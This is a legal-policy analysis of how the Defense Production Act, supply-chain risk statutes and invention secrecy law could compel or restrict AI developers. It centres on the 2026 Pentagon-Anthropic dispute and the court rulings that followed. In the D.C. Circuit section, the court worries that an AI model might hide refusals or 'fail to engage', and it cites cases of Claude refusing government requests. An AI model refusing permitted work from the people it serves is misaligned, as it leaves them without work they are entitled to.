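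Mehra did not deny that the government could make AI companies disclose information. She thought courts would probably defer to Trump if he ordered companies to reveal security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her examples of lawful orders included requiring developers to "evaluate and train" their models to counter hostile uses of AI. That would give officials some say over training, which Biden's mandate did not.

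### Major questions and the end of deference

The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, which would have cost billions of dollars and closed dozens of plants.

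The reporting mandate was tiny by comparison. BIS expected it to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would have cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. Mehra conceded that she had no dollar figures, but she argued that compliance could delay products and put American companies at a disadvantage. The mandate did not require anyone to delay a product, though a company's lawyers might have delayed one anyway out of caution.

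The political side of the doctrine fits better. Mehra counted 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, 80 of which became law, and more than 120 in Congress, only a handful of which did. A judge could reasonably have concluded that Congress was still deciding how to regulate AI and had not settled the matter in a 1950 statute. But a challenge would have been difficult because BIS claimed only a power to collect information, which Congress had plainly granted in some form. If BIS had used section 705 to approve or block releases, the doctrine would have been a strong objection.

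It was also uncertain whether the doctrine applied to presidents. Appeals courts had disagreed about this when they reviewed Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors. Mehra said only that it was "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to an executive order. A final BIS rule would have been a more conventional target because it would have been an agency regulation.

BIS published its draft rule ten weeks after the Supreme Court made agency rules easier to challenge in court. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

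*Loper Bright* ended the deference courts gave to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, which would have weakened BIS's position on the meaning of "industry studies" and "administration" of the Act. The change would have mattered less for the rest of section 705, because Congress can still give officials discretion. The Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility, and section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". Judges would still have had to decide where that discretion ended.

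### Compelled speech and confidentiality

A company could also have objected under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The mandate required developers to describe the dangers of their products and what they had done about them. Courts had already recognized software source code as speech in cases about encryption.

In September 2024 a federal appeals court gave this argument some support. It held that X, formerly Twitter, was likely to succeed in challenging part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. California published the reports, and the court thought the law forced companies to express views on contested political subjects.

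BIS had a good reply because it wanted mostly technical facts and did not plan to publish them. Governments routinely demand such facts through tax returns, accident reports and filings with regulators. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to require reports from salt producers if the demand was within its authority, reasonably definite and relevant. The case did not concern free speech, but it shows how much room courts give the government to impose ordinary reporting duties. A question about a cluster's location would have been safe, but an open-ended one asking a company to assess its model's risks to society would have been more vulnerable to challenge.

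The government also relied on confidentiality to answer commercial worries, and section 705(d) protects it with the same maximum penalties that companies face for refusing to report. But the present text forbids publication and disclosure without mentioning other federal agencies. Congress once explicitly barred officials from passing price-control data to most other agencies, but it repealed that rule in 1992. A company therefore could not be sure that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would never see its answers.

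### Who objected, and why no court ruled

Trade groups and Republicans quickly objected to the order. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it an "AI red tape wishlist" that would end up "significantly expanding the power of the federal government over American innovation". Those three companies had joined the White House's voluntary commitments three months earlier. In March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Republican Nancy Mace held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". In June Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Raimondo over the use of the Act, and in July the Republican platform promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation".

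NetChoice and the platform attacked the order as a whole, objecting to regulation and its effect on competition. Neither objection depended on the meaning of section 705. A week after Biden signed the order, Morrison Foerster raised the narrower question of what section 705 means but left it open.

A lawsuit would have faced practical obstacles. A draft rule is not final, so a company could not ordinarily challenge it in court. The January 2024 survey was binding, but a company had to refuse it or sue to test it in court, and at least some recipients completed it. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to extend the reporting before BIS had issued a final rule.

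### Expiry and renewal

Section 705 expires with most of the Act on a date set in section 717(a), but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) continues to review foreign takeovers after that date.

Senator Tim Scott introduced a simple one-year extension of the Act in April 2025, and a House bill would have added six years, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial legislative site. Neither became law before the Act lapsed that October. Congress has since renewed it three times by attaching short extensions to larger laws. The second extension came in the annual defense authorization act of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the third in the stopgap funding law of September 2026, which runs to 11 December. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire, but members were voting to fund the government,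 so the margins are weak evidence of support for the Act.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the House bill H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. Its new limits fall mainly on Title I. Besides the emergency conditions, the bill would cap controls on the civilian distribution of a material at one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). These limits would not restrict Section 705, which is in Title VII. The bill also gives public health more weight in the definition of national defense, which would make it easier to justify asking AI developers about pathogens.

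In June 2026, House members also tried to attach a renewal to other legislation. Representative Gary Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have changed only the expiry date, moving it to 2031. Another amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) repeated parts of H.R. 7688's rewrite. Neither had become law when Congress passed the September stopgap.

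Scott's bill, Palmer's amendment and the stopgap's extension change only a date, so they neither allow nor forbid using section 705 on AI. The Congressional Research Service's summary of H.R. 7688 lists no AI provision either.

If Congress lets the Act lapse again, section 705 may not disappear at once. Its text gives the president the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". That is hard to reconcile with the expiry clause, which ends section 705 along with most of Title VII. The extra two years probably let officials finish business from before the lapse, such as checking whether companies had obeyed old orders. The government can also still prosecute earlier violations. A new AI survey would be much harder to defend during those two years, because most of the Act it was supposed to help administer would have expired.

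## Can the Act force a developer to hand over or change a model?

Section 705 lets the government collect information from companies. To control what a company does with its product, the government needs Title I, which can make an AI developer sell the military a model it already sells and serve the military before other customers. Whether Title I can also remove the developer's conditions of use is unsettled, and an order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. No court has decided how Title I applies to AI models. The government came close to a test in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

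### How a priority-rated order works

The main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), gives the president two powers. He can require a company to put a defense contract ahead of its other work and, "for the purpose of assuring such priority", make the company accept the contract. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets.

President Obama's 2012 order delegated these powers to cabinet secretaries and gave the Commerce Department authority over most industrial goods and services. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers that authority through rules called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and the Pentagon places most of the orders.

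A priority-rated order is a purchase order with a rating, a required delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the company must comply. A company must fill orders rated DO before any unrated work, and orders rated DX before both. It must also pass the rating on to any suppliers whose parts or services it needs to fill the order. An AI developer with a rated order might therefore have to place a rated order with the cloud company whose chips it rents.

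The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Being busy with unrated work is no excuse. If the company can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It may refuse on a few grounds, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The main ones are:

- the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
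- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- filling the order would break another Commerce Department regulation or order issued under the Act or related defense laws.

The third ground could matter for AI because developers use new models internally before they sell them. A developer could cite it to refuse an order for a model used only inside the company. Once the developer had supplied the model to customers, it would have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had supplied.

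A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order risks the same fine, prison term and injunctions as one that withholds information under section 705. The government pays companies that comply, but they can't charge it more than they charge for comparable orders or impose different terms.

Complying with an order might also force a developer to break contracts with other customers. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from liability for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a developer had promised a bank a fixed amount of capacity and a rated order used it up, the bank could not recover damages for the shortfall. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied section 707 to McDonnell Douglas's late deliveries of airliners to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. It held that the protection could cover delays caused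 by informal government requests for priority as well as by formal ratings.

The shield does not require the government to reimburse a company's losses. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military tried to recover the cost of settling with veterans from the government, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

### Could the government reserve computing capacity?

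A rated order gives one buyer priority, while allocation lets the government decide who gets a product and for what purpose. BIS's rules describe three forms of allocation. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as diverting materials from one purpose to another. An allotment caps the quantity that may go to a particular use.

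All three could in principle apply to a data center. The Act defines "facilities" to include all types of buildings and services relating to their use, but excludes farms, places of worship and private homes. A set-aside could reserve part of a cluster for military work, and an allotment could limit how much of the cluster is used to train commercial models. Such an allotment would give the government more influence over training than the 2023 mandate did.

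If the government reserved a fifth of a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, and ran that share at a third of its maximum speed, it would take about 174 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2023 order made a model reportable. A commercial training run that would have taken 100 days on the whole cluster would take 125 on the remainder. The state could therefore get enough computing for a very large model without stopping the owner's work.

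Allocation has stricter legal conditions than a rated order. BIS's rules reserve it for cases in which rated orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. The Act requires a scarcity finding before the president controls civilian distribution, but that finding applies only to materials, and rented computing time looks more like a service. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, whose research found that officials had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

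The government probably wouldn't need allocation to get computing time. Cloud companies already sell it, so they could hardly reject a rated order on the ground that they do not supply the item, and they would have to put rated orders ahead of commercial ones. If the Pentagon ordered enough, a developer that rents its chips could lose access to some of them without receiving an order itself. To get a frontier model, the government would also need the weights, or engineers who could train new ones.

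### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, versions of the model for national security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

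The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

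In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

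Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons for the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI could do things existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

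Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon made operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. He also repeated a claim that Anthropic had complained to Palantir, a software company that supplied Claude to the military, about Claude's use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied the claim.

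Both sides had a reasonable point about who should decide. A military can't easily plan around a supplier that may object mid-operation, and Michael later testified that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission when it needed an exception. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits in its earlier contract, and its security officers had cleared Anthropic while those limits were in force. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop any operation.

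### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Hegseth might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

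The court took this account of the meeting from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Axios reported a more aggressive version of the second threat, quoting a senior defense official who said the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt the model to the Pentagon's needs, "without any safeguards". The law treats a demand to remove two clauses from a contract differently from a demand to change the model.

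The Pentagon also could not drop Anthropic as easily as its ultimatum implied. Claude was then the only AI model in use on the military's classified systems. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," an official told Axios before the meeting. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work, and the Pentagon was in talks with OpenAI and Google.

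Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic.

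Neither post mentioned the Defense Production Act. The government chose to expel the supplier rather than force it to supply. One likely reason is that the government can designate a supplier without its help, but an order to provide or alter a model depends on the company's engineers doing the work. An order under Title I would also have let Anthropic ask a court at once whether the Act applied. Hegseth's post still declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" service for up to six months, but it cited no law requiring the company to do so. That was never tested, because Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover.

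### What could Title I have compelled?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, analyzed Hegseth's threat the day after the meeting. He argued that the Act's power to compel a developer depended on whether the government demanded the same model without the contractual limits or a retrained model.

Title I clearly allows the Pentagon to demand the product Anthropic already sold, on the existing terms but ahead of its other customers, and the Pentagon already places such "rated orders" for software. That kind of order was not at issue. It would not have helped Hegseth, because the Pentagon already had Claude on those terms.

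The more likely demand was for the same model on new terms, without the two limits. The government could argue that the product and its weights would stay the same and only the contract would change. It could cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thought neither argument decisive, though he believed the breadth of the allocation clause "arguably tilts" toward the government.

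The text supports the government's case less than that. Rozenshtein groups the power to make a company accept a contract with the allocation power, but the statute ties forced acceptance to "assuring such priority". The dispute was about terms, and no customer was ahead of the Pentagon in a queue for Claude. The rule against different terms for rated orders would not have helped either, because it entitles the government only to what comparable buyers get, and no comparable buyer had Claude without the limits.

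The remaining option is allocation, which BIS's rules reserve for shortages and severe disruption, and Claude was not in short supply. The Commerce Department could change its rules, or direct a company to accept an order that the rules would normally let it refuse. But a court would probably be skeptical if the government rewrote its shortage rules to win one contract dispute.

The most extreme demand would have been for a retrained model. The rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and judges would find it harder to treat a retrained model as the product Anthropic already supplies. This is partly because, according to the court record, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it.

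The government could argue from the Act's text, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, that retraining a model could be a service. Baker reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the Act can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Anthropic had already built special models for national security customers, which makes it harder for the company to say that it doesn't do this kind of work. A defense consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue that Claude's military version was custom-built and therefore not the sort of commercial product the Act covers. That argument could backfire, since it shows that Anthropic sells custom work to the government.

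Baker himself thought that if Congress meant to compel companies to make new products, the law should say so clearly. The major questions doctrine would support that view. Rozenshtein compared the situation to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work, and a magistrate judge in New York refused the request. The Defense Production Act explicitly authorizes compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case than the FBI did.

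Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment issue. If a developer's training choices are expression, an order to remove a model's refusals would compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic decisions about what to show users are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

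Rozenshtein did not discuss an order for the weights themselves. The rules would favor a developer that had never sold its weights, because it could argue that they are an item it does not supply. The government might classify the weights as technical information and try to allocate them, but that would be close to the requisition power that Congress let lapse. A developer that sells or licenses its weights to some customers would have a much weaker defense. So would a developer whose model already runs on the government's own systems, as Claude Gov did, because the government would then mainly want permission to use what it had.

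A company that received a disputed order would most likely obey under protest and ask a court for an emergency halt, because willful refusal is a crime. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act's use on AI, expected this response. Rozenshtein added that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat. Other developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, so their agreement is not evidence that the threat worked.

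### Indispensable and a risk

Hegseth threatened to penalize Anthropic for its refusal by treating the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Rozenshtein found these positions hard to reconcile, and the California court later used the contradiction as evidence against the government.

The positions are not strictly contradictory. A military that relies on one supplier is more vulnerable to that supplier's refusals, so Anthropic could have been a risk because it was indispensable. That reasoning would justify finding another supplier or refusing to buy Claude, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes uniforms for the Army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's post required.

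The government's conduct after the designation also suggested that it was bargaining. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April the White House and several agencies discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The government still used coercion, however, and put export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

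### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes. On 9 March Anthropic challenged one designation in the federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither case concerned an order under the Defense Production Act.

Early rulings differed. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts,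 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings split as well:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Date and result | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2 to 1 |
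| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

Lin held that the designation violated section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government backed away from that claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the military had installed it. Section 3252 also did not authorize Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

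Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's separate claim that the government's actions had violated the separation of powers, and she said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in Washington, thought the ruling gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, he agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

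The D.C. Circuit found this kind of uncertainty enough under the 2018 law, which also covers a person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into a model manipulated its design and operation. The law did not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could worry that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

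He also rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its statements about AI policy.

The factual basis for the Washington ruling is open to criticism. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court relied on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which had stronger safeguards than Claude Gov. The majority's broader worry was still reasonable, because a developer decides how each new model behaves and a customer can't find every hidden refusal by testing.

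Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority left contractors to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The government's winning argument in Washington would weaken its case under Title I. If Anthropic's limits are built into the model, removing them means making a new model, and an order to do that is the hardest kind to defend. If the limits are only in the contract, as the record in San Francisco indicated, the government has a better case under Title I, but Anthropic looks much less like a manipulator of its own product.

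Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement, and warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The designation can't give the government an unrestricted model, but it can do some of what Title I might have done by making it very expensive for a developer to refuse to supply one.

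Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found its reasons afterward (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse takes this record as a sign that the court will probably hear this case too (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

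### The Act and Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the Act came up in a dispute unrelated to military supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair, amid questions about whether Chinese intelligence had targeted him. The board said it did not plan to bring him back, but it reinstated him on 23 November. Trump said he had spoken to the board and "convinced them".

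The *Washington Post* then reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the Act as leverage over the board. The *Post*'s account, relayed in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), rested on three unnamed people. One official said the government could have used the law to make Nvidia devote more of its output to military work, at the expense of its profits. A Pentagon official told Cook that the discussions "never happened" and that none of the officials named had proposed using the law this way.

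The reports also disagree about how far the idea went. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* presented it in its headline as a proposal floated to Trump. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reported that it was unclear whether the idea reached him, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not regarded the talks as a threat. The evidence is too limited to show that the Act influenced the outcome.

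The legal case would have been weak. The Act doesn't let the president choose a company's chief executive. Officials would have had to use rated orders as a punishment, but BIS's rules forbid using a rated order to get more of an item than the buyer needs. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Post* that the law gave officials no basis for swamping Nvidia with government orders, and that export controls would work better. Such a threat could still worry a board, since the company would lose sales while it waited for a court to rule.

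### The steel mills and the power to seize a plant

The Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling, *Youngstown*, sets the outer limit on what a president can do here. Truman seized the steel mills to keep production going during a war, a better reason than any in the Anthropic dispute, but he lost because no statute allowed the seizure. The majority noted that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947. A president who took over an AI laboratory on his own authority would face the same objection. Congress has not rejected such a power over AI, but it did let the Act's requisition title expire.

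One statute, 50 U.S.C. 3816, still allows a seizure. It is part of the Selective Service Act of 1948 and lets the president order goods for the armed forces from any plant, mine or other facility capable of producing them. The government must tell the company that it is using this law, and Congress must have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. The company must then give the order the priority the president sets and fill it on time. If it refuses or fails, the president may take immediate possession of its facilities and have a government agency run them. The government must pay fair compensation. A company officer who willfully refuses commits a felony, with up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

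Justice Tom Clark relied partly on this law in his separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He thought Truman could have placed orders with the steel companies and seized their mills if they did not deliver, and that the president had to follow such procedures because Congress had provided them. The law is also a backup for the Defense Production Act because it does not depend on Congress renewing that Act. When the Act lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied on this law in January 1991 to keep military orders moving.

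The law would be hard to apply to an AI developer. It covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services, so the government would first have to persuade a court that a model, or access to one, is an article. The seizure clause applies only to facilities "of such person", meaning the company that failed to fill the order. Many frontier developers train and run their models in data centers owned by cloud companies, which would not have refused any order. Seizing the developer's own property might give the government the offices and any copies of the weights on machines there, but the government could not make the researchers stay.

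## Can the government order AI research to be kept secret?

The government can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention that appears in a US patent application. It has no general power to classify AI research that a private company or university does on its own and never tries to patent. Nuclear weapons and related nuclear technology are the only subjects on which Congress has made information secret regardless of who produced it. Extending that approach to AI would require a new statute, which would face serious First Amendment objections.

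### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time in return for publishing how it works. Defense agencies worry about that publication. Congress let the government hold back sensitive patents in both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act, which Truman signed in February 1952, extended that power to peacetime.

The process starts when an inventor files an application with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The US Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* provides two routes to a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the head of the agency concerned decides whether publication might be "detrimental to the national security". If it has none, the Commissioner of Patents first decides whether publication might be detrimental and, if so, shows the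 application to the Defense Department and other designated defense agencies. One of them must then conclude that disclosure would be detrimental, which is a stricter test than whether it might be. In either case, the commissioner must issue the order once the agency asks for it.

A secrecy order stops the USPTO from publishing the application or granting the patent, and it forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. It lasts up to a year, but the agency that requested it can have it renewed each year, without limit, by finding that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, or during a national emergency declared by the president, an order continues without renewal. Truman's 1950 emergency kept orders in force this way until the late 1970s. Since 1976 presidents have had to name the emergency powers they intend to use, so the emergencies that support today's economic sanctions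 have not kept secrecy orders in force without renewal.

The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The first lets the inventor use the technical data widely but controls disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. The second treats the application like any other classified document, and the third, a general order, covers everything else. An applicant can appeal to the secretary of commerce, or petition the USPTO to lift or loosen the order. The USPTO forwards petitions to the defense agency for a decision, and expects about five a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or allow a disclosure.

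Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The inventor can also forfeit the application and any claim to compensation. An inventor needs a license to seek a foreign patent on an American invention within six months of filing in the United States, and willfully filing without one carries the same penalties.

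An inventor can claim compensation once the USPTO confirms that it would grant the patent without the secrecy order. The agency that requested the order can settle the claim, or pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the inventor to sue for the rest. But inventors find it hard to prove a loss because the order stops them from approaching possible customers.

Rehan (2026), in *Breaking Silence*, a book critical of the Invention Secrecy Act, describes the case of Budimir Damnjanovic, who invented a spray to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. He applied for a patent in 2007 and received a secrecy order in 2009. The USPTO found the invention patentable in 2011, but the Air Force refused him compensation in 2012. He sued in 2014, alleging an unconstitutional restraint on his speech and a taking of his property. The government lifted the order in January 2015 and later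 settled, so no court ruled on either claim.

### More than 6,500 orders in force

The USPTO counts secrecy orders by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a record of official data that the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood maintains.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
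|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 figures are less certain. Rehan gives the total and credits Aftergood with the data. The other figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article dated earlier than the figures it reports. The figures do add up, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

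New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, but none applied to a private inventor, meaning one without government funding or a government contract. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders. The USPTO received about 475,000 new patent applications in fiscal 2025 (USPTO, 2026), or roughly 4,700 for every new secrecy order.

Nobody outside the government knows exactly which fields the orders cover. Most seem to involve military technology, but officials have not released the current screening criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). A 2009 Pentagon list that later became public includes explosives, propulsion, navigation and computers. The National Security Agency used the Act against private cryptographic inventions in 1978. In 1991, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders, and the subjects that year included semiconductors and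 software. AI software could therefore fall within the screened fields. Rehan's website claims that AI patents are "now entering the suppression pipeline" but does not identify any.

### What the Act would do to a new training algorithm

Suppose a frontier developer invents a training algorithm that gets the same results with a tenth of the computation. A rival state with few advanced chips would badly want it. The algorithm would also cut a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁵, well below the reporting threshold in the 2023 order.

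If the company files for a patent, the Act applies in full. A defense agency could ask for a secrecy order, which would bar the company from disclosing the algorithm to anyone who did not already know it. Orders have typically applied this ban even to a company's own employees, so the company might need a permit to tell a newly hired engineer. But the Act penalizes disclosure, not use, so engineers who already knew the algorithm could keep training models with it. The company could probably also sell access to those models, because using a chatbot does not reveal how the developer trained it.

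The disclosure penalties also apply only while an order is in force, and only to people who know about it. A company that posted a paper about the algorithm on the day it filed would not violate a secrecy order. A rival that independently discovered the same method and did not know about the order could also publish it.

If the company publishes the algorithm without filing for a patent, the government has no application to keep secret. US law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, and an agency could still ask for a secrecy order then, but other laboratories might already have had the method for months.

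If the company keeps the algorithm in-house, the USPTO has nothing to screen, and the government may not know the algorithm exists. Commerce officials could ask about it in a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. But that section's confidentiality rule binds the officials who receive the answers, not the company, which could still share the algorithm with anyone, subject to export controls.

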